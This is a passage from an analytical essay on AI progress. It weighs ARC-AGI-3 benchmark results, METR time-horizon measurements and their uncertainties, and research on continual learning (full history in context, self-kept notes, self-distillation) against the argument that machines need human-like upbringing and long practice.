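| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
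| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | no score |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal's report on ARC Prize's December results gives Claude Fable 5.2 a slightly higher score, 81.2%, which is still the best on the standard setup. Systems built specifically for the games have also improved. Tufa Labs won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58% and the 2026 competition with 72.56%, using a program that runs offline.

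### The dispute over memory

OpenAI had complained about the test in July. The official setup at the time deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, keeping only its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used a summary instead of deleting old moves, as it does in its own products. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

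ARC Prize had kept its setup simple because the software around a model, called a harness, can contain a lot of human insight. One harness, built by Duke University researchers, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Such a score partly measures how well the researchers understood the game. According to Noqta, a technology blog, Chollet would bar harnesses made for the benchmark but allow general settings that any customer can switch on. ARC Prize now reports both setups separately because, it says, they "answer different evaluation questions".

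Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard setup. She also points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none. That is 34 points higher than its score on the standard setup at maximum effort.

Her criticism of the comparison is right, but her headline goes too far, because most of the improvement must come from the model. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same settings. Astra also did far better than Sol on the standard setup. Sol's 38.3% is from the public games and Astra's 99.9% is from private ones, and ARC Prize has described each set as the harder one in different documents. But ARC Prize expects a system's scores on the two sets to be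 within 15 points of each other, so the choice of games is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60.

The adapter seems the fairer setup for comparing models with people. A person in the test centre remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, without having to reconstruct it from notes before every move. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. It also tests whether a model can decide what to write down, which it will need to do for any job too long to fit in its input.

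Harnesses also show what the earlier models were missing. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this help, Sol scored 95% on the public games, and a combination of two Claude models scored 99%. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%.

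This resembles what happened when Han and McClelland gave Llama the finished ranking. The models could work with a well-organised description of the problem but didn't produce one unless made to. Astra produced one without such a harness. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. The most successful people in the chess task did roughly the same.

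### What the games leave out

Patel objected that pretrained models still don't learn new skills as easily as educated adults do. Astra does in these games, where it works out unfamiliar rules without instructions and in fewer moves than most people need. This is strong evidence against the view that machines can learn new things only from enormous amounts of practice.

Astra's score doesn't show that a machine could reach that point with as little experience as a child has. Astra learned the games quickly, but only after long and expensive training that the score doesn't account for. OpenAI may also have included similar games in that training. ARC Prize keeps most of its games private to limit this advantage, but a developer can still generate large numbers of similar ones, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier puzzles.

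The score also ignores how much reasoning a model does between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 at the retail prices ARC Prize uses, or about $340 for each of the set's 55 games. Human testers received around $130 for a session of about nine attempted games, plus $5 for each one they finished, or less than $20 a game. Astra used moves more efficiently than people did but cost much more per game, though the price of running models can fall quickly.

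Nothing in the games changes while the player is thinking. The controls are few, and the player can tell when a level is over. A mistake uses up a few moves, and the player can restart the level. The employee who opened a branch in a new town had none of these advantages. Her landlord could back out while she was still deciding, and she might not learn for a year whether she had chosen the right street.

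People on both sides of the dispute have warned against reading too much into a high score. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, when models were still failing the benchmark, that solving it wouldn't mean anyone had built general AI, though failing it would be good evidence that nobody had. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, called Astra impressive on the day it came out, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody yet knew how robustly it could model new situations. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported a perfect score for the newer model, along with users' complaints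 about its faults.

The games are also short. Successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, while general agency requires pursuing a goal for weeks or months.

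## Long tasks without equally long training

An adult can pursue a project for a year, through setbacks and changes of plan. One premise of the argument from childhood is that a learner gets this ability only by practising on tasks that last about as long. If so, a program could learn to run a branch office for a year only by running a great many branch offices for a year each.

Feedback on long tasks is scarce. Suppose a company's new branch closes after twelve months. Its manager made thousands of decisions, and she can't tell from the closure whether the location, the prices or the second person she hired was to blame. Shorter exercises may not help, because some mistakes, such as signing too long a lease, do no harm for months.

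### What a long horizon would cost

Cotra built this premise into her 2020 forecast. Her horizon length is the amount of experience a model must go through to get one useful training signal, and it enters the cost of training directly:

training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, H is the horizon length in seconds, and N is the number of samples, which she estimated from the size of the network. A network that predicts the next word gets a signal about once a second. One that learns from annual profits gets a signal once in:

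60 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 31.5 million seconds

If F and N stay the same, moving from the first kind of training to the second multiplies the cost about 30 million times. Take Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second for F, and suppose the network needs ten trillion samples:

H = 1 second: 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations

H = 1 year: 10¹⁶ × (3.15 × 10⁷) × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10³⁶ operations

The largest training runs of 2026 use roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first total is 500 times that, which developers might reach in a few years, and the second is about 16 billion times that.

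Cotra didn't know which horizon length was right, so she divided her forecast among three ranges: 1 second to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to about 12 days, and 12 days to about 32 years. The longest horizon is about as long as the upbringing on which the lifetime anchor is based. These ranges account for most of the spread in her estimates for neural networks.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This differs from horizon length, which describes how a model trains. If the premise is right, a model's time horizon can't get far beyond the length of the tasks it was trained on.

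### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the data on time horizons comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its method has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains, the original ones took people between one second and 16 hours.
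2. People with the relevant skills do the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has succeeded at a task, it estimates how long the task would take.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

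The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k sets how steeply success falls with length. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures make k about 0.8 and imply that GPT-5 has roughly a one-in-four chance at a task that takes a person eight hours.

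When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the leading models almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes and rarely at tasks of more than about four hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the individual steps. The best horizon was then about an hour, and it has grown quickly since:

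| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | a few seconds |
| Best model in March 2025 | early 2025 | about 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models in November 2026 | 2026 | up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

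Growth in time horizons has also sped up. METR first estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. By November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at about 3.6 months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 raises annual growth from about threefold to tenfold.

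An increase from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months is a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's figure. The starting and ending values come from different sets of tasks, so this rate needn't match METR's exactly.

### What the models practised on

Developers generally don't publish how long their training episodes last, so outsiders can't compare the 27 hours with the longest training tasks. They do know that pretraining, which corrects the model at every token, has about the shortest horizon possible, and they know roughly what changed when progress sped up.

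Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's time horizon. The best explanation was the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models have improved two to three times as fast as other models on those three measures. Developers began using more reinforcement learning at about the same time. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model immediately.

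None of this requires training episodes that last for months, and there isn't much time for them between releases. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its time horizon.

The amount of computation also counts against the premise. Cotra's lowest estimate for neural networks, which assumed horizons between a second and 17 minutes, was 10³¹ operations. The largest training runs of 2026 used the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10²⁹, adjusting for better methods since 2020. Models therefore learned to complete some day-long tasks with about a seventieth of the computation she expected even with short horizons. However, she was estimating the requirements for transformative AI, which would have to do much more than pass METR's tests.

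Practice on short tasks could be enough. Suppose a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. That chance is about 1.15% for a time horizon of one hour and about 0.043% for 27 hours. A model that learns to make fewer mistakes, or to notice and fix them, gets a longer time horizon even if every task it practises on lasts ten minutes.

Real results don't fit this calculation perfectly. If mistakes were equally likely in every minute, a model's horizon at 80% success would be about a third of its horizon at 50%. GPT-5's was less than a fifth, so some short tasks are evidently hard for reasons other than their length.

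The evidence is also consistent with a weaker premise, that a model must practise on tasks about as long, by human measure, as the ones it will do. A model can write and test in minutes a program that would take a person all day, so a developer could give it thousands of such tasks within a week. If developers did this, the models practised on tasks about as long as the ones they can now finish. The results rule out the idea that learning to do day-long tasks requires practice attempts that each take months or years, but they don't show that a model trained only on one-hour tasks could do a month-long one.

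The training may also carry over only partly to other conditions. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code for a machine learning problem, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress didn't speed up because developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to be sure of spotting a change.

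Greenblatt had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached less than a third of that, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

### How reliable the numbers are

The time horizon of any one model is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to a comment under *how to game the metr plot*. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who now works at METR, says the tests were almost too easy by then. They included only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

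With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the estimates more. When METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake early that year, its time horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less.

The human times are another weak point. METR treats the average time for a task as exact, although it may come from only a few people and ignores everyone who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with these uncertainties included:

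- Counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks turn out to be harder for people than METR had assumed.
- A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

If the 27-hour estimate is off by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so an error that size matters little for judging whether horizons are growing fast.

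METR may have recruited stronger people for harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If it did, its times for hard tasks are too short compared with its times for easy ones, and horizons have grown even faster than the chart shows.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption behind METR's curve that multiplying a task's length by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, all of which took place above 30 minutes.

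The data is much less useful for predicting future progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves that match past results equally well but give very different forecasts. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a working month of about 167 hours in the autumn of 2027 and a working year about twelve months later.

### Work that a computer can't mark

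METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, but most jobs depend partly on judgement, so Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them, but the models do worse on judgement.

In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, a large part of what METR's own researchers do. Those researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

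Models have improved even at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated them "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

These failures are poor evidence that long tasks need long practice. Models are also worse than people at scoring arguments, which doesn't take long. The difficulty seems to be that no program can check whether a model's judgement was good during training. For some work, though, feedback is both slow and unclear. A researcher who chooses a new direction may not learn for a year whether it was a good choice, and even then someone has to decide what counts as success. Cotra's long horizons are still a plausible description of learning to make such choices.

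### What happens inside the companies

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results.

A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported less favorable results. Without human help, agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

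Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this data, along with figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, to argue that METR's trend greatly exaggerates what AI can do at work. He compares task lengths at 80% success. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours from its scores on other benchmarks. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, which gives:

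26.7 hours ÷ 133 ≈ 12 minutes at OpenAI

26.7 hours ÷ 177 ≈ 9 minutes at Google

When Naam makes the fairer comparison, using the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which is still a very large gap. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

But the choice of 80% makes the gap look wider. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours and 80% of those lasting 12 minutes, a curve of METR's type through both points crosses 50% at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours that public models reach on METR's new tasks. METR's 80% horizons are also less reliable than its 50% ones. METR (2026) acknowledges that its curve has too few parameters to fit both ends separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.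 *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the error in the 80% figures at about a factor of ten.

Naam's main point still holds after these corrections. Agents do much worse on the work employees give them than on METR's tests, and he is right that a benchmark limited to tasks a computer can grade will leave out messy ones. He also considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Such a task counts against the agent, while METR excludes people's failed attempts when calculating how long tasks take humans.

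But his data doesn't support the premise about long practice. An agent that fails at a fifth of its 12-minute tasks is failing for some reason other than their length. It may lack information about how the company's software fits together, or about what the person who wrote the request wanted. A human newcomer would have the same trouble, and practising on year-long projects elsewhere wouldn't fix it.

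### Why 27 hours isn't a measure of maturity

A 27-hour time horizon refers to how long the task would take a skilled adult with decades of upbringing, schooling and work behind them. It therefore doesn't correspond to a stage of human development, or mean that the model could be left alone for three days like a human worker. A ten-year-old can't do a one-hour programming task, but she can spend a whole summer trying to persuade her parents to get a dog, changing tactics when one fails. A time horizon for software is little evidence of that kind of persistence.

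The 27-hour horizon is also a poor measure of how long a model can work without supervision, because the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. If its curve is as steep as GPT-5's, its horizon is about five hours at 80% success and only about six minutes at 99%. These figures are rough, given the problems with METR's curve away from the middle, but they show how much the horizon depends on the success rate required. If half of all three-day projects failed, an employer would want to check the work much more often than every three days.

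METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the model to an adult with little background knowledge of the work, such as a new hire or a contractor found online, rather than to a typical employee. A colleague who has worked on the same program for two years may finish in an hour what takes the newcomer a day. So an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can do the eight hours of work that an experienced professional does in a day. METR also expects horizons to differ greatly between fields, and found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks.

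### Whether long projects are made of short ones

A machine might not need a year-long time horizon for a year-long project. Cotra argues that longer work is easier to divide. Two people can't usefully share the search for one bug, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work on a simple browser game is a little easier to split, although the parts keep affecting one another. A month's work on an online shop is easier still, because one person can build the checkout while another builds the stock system.

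She suspects that most projects lasting many months are really a series of tasks lasting a few weeks each, just as a test of a hundred sums is a hundred short tasks. A mathematician who spends a year on one hard conjecture might be an exception. If nearly all work can be divided this way, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size, with some dividing up the work, others doing the parts, and all keeping careful records.

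*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* supports this by pointing out that if the average employee of an AI company stays for less than a year, then people who each work on a project for less than a year can still do valuable research together. The post also reports a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI could begin seriously improving itself with a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months. That falls between Cotra's middle range and the lower part of her longest one.

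Cotra cites two early examples from software: a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Agents built both, though with flaws, and a person working alone would have needed weeks or months. But these projects had unusually exact specifications. People had already decided what a browser or a compiler should do, and an agent could test each part as it went.

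Cotra doubts that the method will work fully for other projects. People on a team do better when each understands the whole project, including much that nobody writes down in a list of tasks. Someone also has to divide up the work, and she guesses that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people with no wider knowledge to finish it might itself be a two-month task.

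## Learning that lasts: the case of the new employee

Cotra's doubt about dividing up long projects concerns knowledge that people pick up at work and never write down. The workplace version of the argument from childhood relies on the same kind of knowledge. In her first months, a new employee makes mistakes, colleagues correct her, and she learns from the corrections until she is worth her salary. A language model starts each session without the earlier corrections unless someone supplies them again.

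### Saxophone lessons by letter

Patel made this case in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write. He rated their work five out of ten, but his main complaint was that it never got better. His human editors had improved by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked.

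Patel compared the way users teach models, by rewriting their instructions, to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student plays until she makes a mistake, and the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become, because no student gets to practise.

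The models did learn within a session. When he rewrote their first few bad paragraphs, their suggestions for the next one improved, but the improvement was gone by the following session. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Patel had given up too early. If a few rewritten paragraphs help, Patel could save a collection of them and start every session with it. Mowshowitz added that some employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years, so a hundred hours of tinkering is little by comparison. He also quotes a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that people learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from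 each correction, but Greenblatt considers these to be differences of degree.

Mowshowitz's suggestion is a good answer for writing style, which examples can convey, but a weaker one for skills that people can't put into words.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the problem is more fundamental. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he told Patel that language models learn what people would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what happens when it acts. In his view, such an agent needs a goal that makes some actions better than others, and it has to keep learning from the results all its life. Sutton doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world.

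Sutton also said that a model makes no changes when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that models working on a maths problem sometimes switch approaches when the first is failing. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by trial and error, so Sutton's claim is true of a model's weights but not of its behaviour within a session.

His more general argument is the "big world hypothesis", which he and his former student Khurram Javed explain in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent can know the world only roughly, so it has to keep adjusting its knowledge to the part it is in. For example, no amount of schooling would tell a new employee which of her firm's suppliers always delivers late.

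This is a good reason to expect that a machine will have to learn after its training, but it doesn't settle where the machine should store what it learns. Javed accepts that the context (all the input available to the model during a session) can hold some of it, but insists that the weights must be able to change too. He gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

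### Why context is expensive and weights are slow

As a model reads, it computes lists of numbers for each token and keeps them so that attention can consult them later. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a follow-up to his essay on the data gap, Patel compares the size of this store with what training leaves in the weights. His example is Meta's Llama 3, in the version with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

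Weights: (70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits) ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Context: 320 kilobytes = 320 × 1,024 × 8 bits ≈ 2.6 million bits per token

2.6 million ÷ 0.075 ≈ 35 million

The model therefore has about 35 million times as much room for each token in its context as for each token in its training data. This helps explain why it can use a new term after one explanation in a session but needs many examples to learn it in training. However, the figures measure storage, and much of what the model stores about a token may be redundant.

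The same figures show why a session can't go on indefinitely. Suppose an employee works for 1,000 hours in her first six months and takes in 2,000 words an hour. That comes to about 2.7 million tokens, which at 320 kilobytes each would fill about 870 gigabytes, six times as much as the model's weights. Patel estimates that an hour of video is about a million tokens, so a recording of the employee's screen over the six months would need about 330 terabytes. Newer designs store less per token, and Patel doesn't think memory is the main obstacle, but a store that grows with every hour of experience will eventually become too expensive.

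Weights take up the same space however much the model learns, but they are hard to change safely. The network uses the same weights for many things, so an update strong enough to fit one person's corrections can damage unrelated knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Javed explains that developers avoid this by combining examples from many users into each update.

The code editor Cursor does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. According to Patel, Tab learns from more than 400 million requests a day, always by predicting which edits users will accept. So a model in commercial use can keep learning if everyone teaches it the same thing. One employee making a thousand requests a day would need about 1,100 years to make as many as Cursor gets in a day. Javed complains that if he wants to teach his copy something specific, he has to compete with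 100,000 other people.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In his remedy, each weight gets its own learning speed, usually close to zero, so that a new example changes only a few weights. The training program also keeps adding units with random weights to give the network new material to learn with. Javed says developers would have to train a new model this way from the start. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to do this, and Sutton hopes for results in the next couple of years.

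### Keeping the whole history

The simplest remedy is to keep everything in the context. To test whether this helps, researchers have to separate new learning from old knowledge. As *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out, an agent that improves at a familiar kind of task may only be recalling something from pretraining.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built six series of problems, each with a hidden pattern to discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The fewer searches it needs, the more it scores. Halfway through, the tables get new names. Each system went through the problems twice, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh every time. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement it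 had achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (highest possible score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, scored 25.4%. It quickly learned to forecast sales and map radio channels, but barely improved at poker or at working in an unfamiliar codebase. Agents often stuck to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. The formula compares the agents with the highest possible score, not a person, so it doesn't show how far they are behind a new employee.

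Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested newer models on series of three to five machine learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. Agents that kept their history led those that started from scratch by 24.0 points out of 100 after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the end.

Much of the early lead came from reaching a working solution sooner, since an agent scored nothing until it had one. Once the researchers adjusted for when each agent produced its first solution and how good it was, none of the five kept an advantage. At the deadline, only Sonnet 4.6 scored clearly higher with its history than without it, by 7.6 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best without history, scored slightly worse with it, although differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

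In these tests, experience mostly saved the agents time, whereas Patel's editors also got better at the work. But the agents had at most two and a half hours of experience to learn from, and few employees would get much better at their jobs in one morning.

### Writing notes

Notes take up much less memory than a full history, and existing products already use them. They usually preserve less of the benefit, as the gains that Asawa and colleagues measured show:

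| Model | Whole history in context | Notes the model keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Gemini did slightly better with notes, but the difference was within the margin of error. A separate program that picks out memories and retrieves the relevant ones gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 20.2%, about the same as the full history. The most expensive system, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons, produced a gain of only 8.6%.

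Qin and colleagues tested notes in a more controlled way, giving some agents summaries of their own earlier experiments, some summaries from an unrelated series, and some nothing. Compared with the unrelated notes, the relevant ones gave three of the four agents a better first solution but slowed their search for good solutions afterwards. The fourth, Sonnet 4.6, started worse and then searched faster. In one case, very specific notes kept Sonnet working on a weaker type of model, much like an employee who follows last year's handover document too closely.

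A larger test, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), has 120 professional jobs with five linked assignments each. In one job, an engineer lists the bug fixes missing from an old chip design, then uses that list in later assignments, ending with a notice for customers. Agents could keep memories and reusable procedures from one job to the next, but their weights stayed fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the jobs, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

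Those figures can't show that Opus 5 failed to learn, because a single failed assignment ends the job and the later ones count as failed too. A system that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it attempted would pass 46% of all assignments and complete 24% of the jobs, almost exactly what Opus 5 did. Later assignments also have more requirements, so the results may hide some learning. Only a comparison with agents that start afresh for each job could show whether Opus 5 learned, and the exam didn't include one.

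### Moving a session into the weights

Developers could also train the model on what it learned in a session. Training it to repeat the transcript would be a poor way to do this, because people don't get better at a job by memorising every conversation they had there. Patel prefers on-policy self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student:

1. The model works through a session and builds up useful experience in its context.
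2. A copy without that context attempts a task.
3. The experienced copy calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the attempt.
4. A training program adjusts the inexperienced copy's weights to bring its predictions closer to the experienced one's.

The student gets a correction at every token, as in pretraining, and nobody has to write a program to grade its work. The method could therefore also suit jobs that a program can't grade.

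Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained models using a teacher that had expert demonstrations in its context. One model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. It also did better on the new tasks and forgot much less than a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations in the usual way. This is good evidence against the view that adding new skills to a network must ruin the old ones. But learning from expert demonstrations is easier than learning from an ordinary week at work, where nobody has marked which parts are worth remembering.

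Other researchers are working on that step. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a method that extracts lessons from records of an agent's work, trains them into the weights, and repeats the process with the updated model. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reports on a November paper in which a 27-billion-weight model changed some of its own weights. The researchers tested it by damaging the model and having it repair the fault, a more limited task than learning a new job.

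Self-distillation also depends on the agent having learned the right lesson in the session. The agents that held on to mistaken beliefs in the database test would have carried them into every later session.

### Practising in a simulated office

Patel's most speculative remedy, which he calls "dreaming", is for the model to build a simulation of a user's work, practise in it, and update its weights. This would turn a little real experience into a lot of practice, as EfficientZero V2 does with Atari games and Dreamer 4 does with Minecraft.

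An office is much harder to simulate. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming task on identical copies of the software, but Amazon would block them if they all tried the same checkout. Patel expects models to eventually build good copies of such websites. He sees no comparable way to practice winning a court case or an election, where the result depends on people and comes only once.

Sutton calls training on artificial data "a big mistake", because any simulation is tiny compared with the world and leaves out things like what other people are thinking. Javed adds that human engineers have to find and fix a simulator's errors. But neither rejects imagined practice altogether. Javed wants agents to learn their own model of the world from experience and correct it when its predictions fail, which is close to what Patel proposes.

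### Whether long sessions would be enough

Some people at AI companies expect to manage without lasting changes to the weights. As Patel presents their view, inefficient training matters little if the model learns well within a session. If an employee needs six months to become useful, developers could make the context long enough to hold six months of experience. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes the related point that lasting learning can be a property of a whole system even if the language model inside it doesn't learn.

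Copying makes this more practical. A company could bring one session up to speed, save it, and start any number of new sessions from the saved state, so it would have to spend the six months only once. Developers also release new models every few months and can use problems with one model to improve the next. This is a slow form of lasting learning, though it does little to give models knowledge that only one firm has.

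The weak point is how well models use a long history. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that performance may fall when a model works with longer contexts than it was trained on. Asawa and colleagues found that models often failed to reuse what they had learned even when all of it was in their context, so a longer context wouldn't fix the problem by itself.

Patel also objects that it is wasteful for models to improve so little from the work they do for customers. He estimates that companies use 30–50% of their computing power on this work, and hardly any of the experience improves the models. This gives companies a strong reason to work on lasting learning, but it doesn't show that a model needs lasting learning to do a job.

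### Which data shortages would slow progress

If machines keep needing far more examples than people do, a shortage of examples could hold them back in most jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this possibility for three phases of AI progress. In the second phase, AI systems improve AI research so quickly that progress speeds itself up without much new hardware.

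| Phase | What may be in short supply | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Good text for pretraining, and records of how researchers work | Possibly a significant delay |
| AI research that speeds itself up | Material on newly invented methods, and examples better than human experts can give | Some slowing, but probably less than a doubling of the time |
| Learning other jobs | Records of how people do each job | Most work automated within about a year in competitive industries |

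The shortage in the second phase comes from the way models learn about their own field. A model understands today's methods because people have written millions of explanations of them and programs that use them. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists, and one paper won't be enough for a model that needs many examples. The systems would have to write the missing material themselves, which takes time and computing power.

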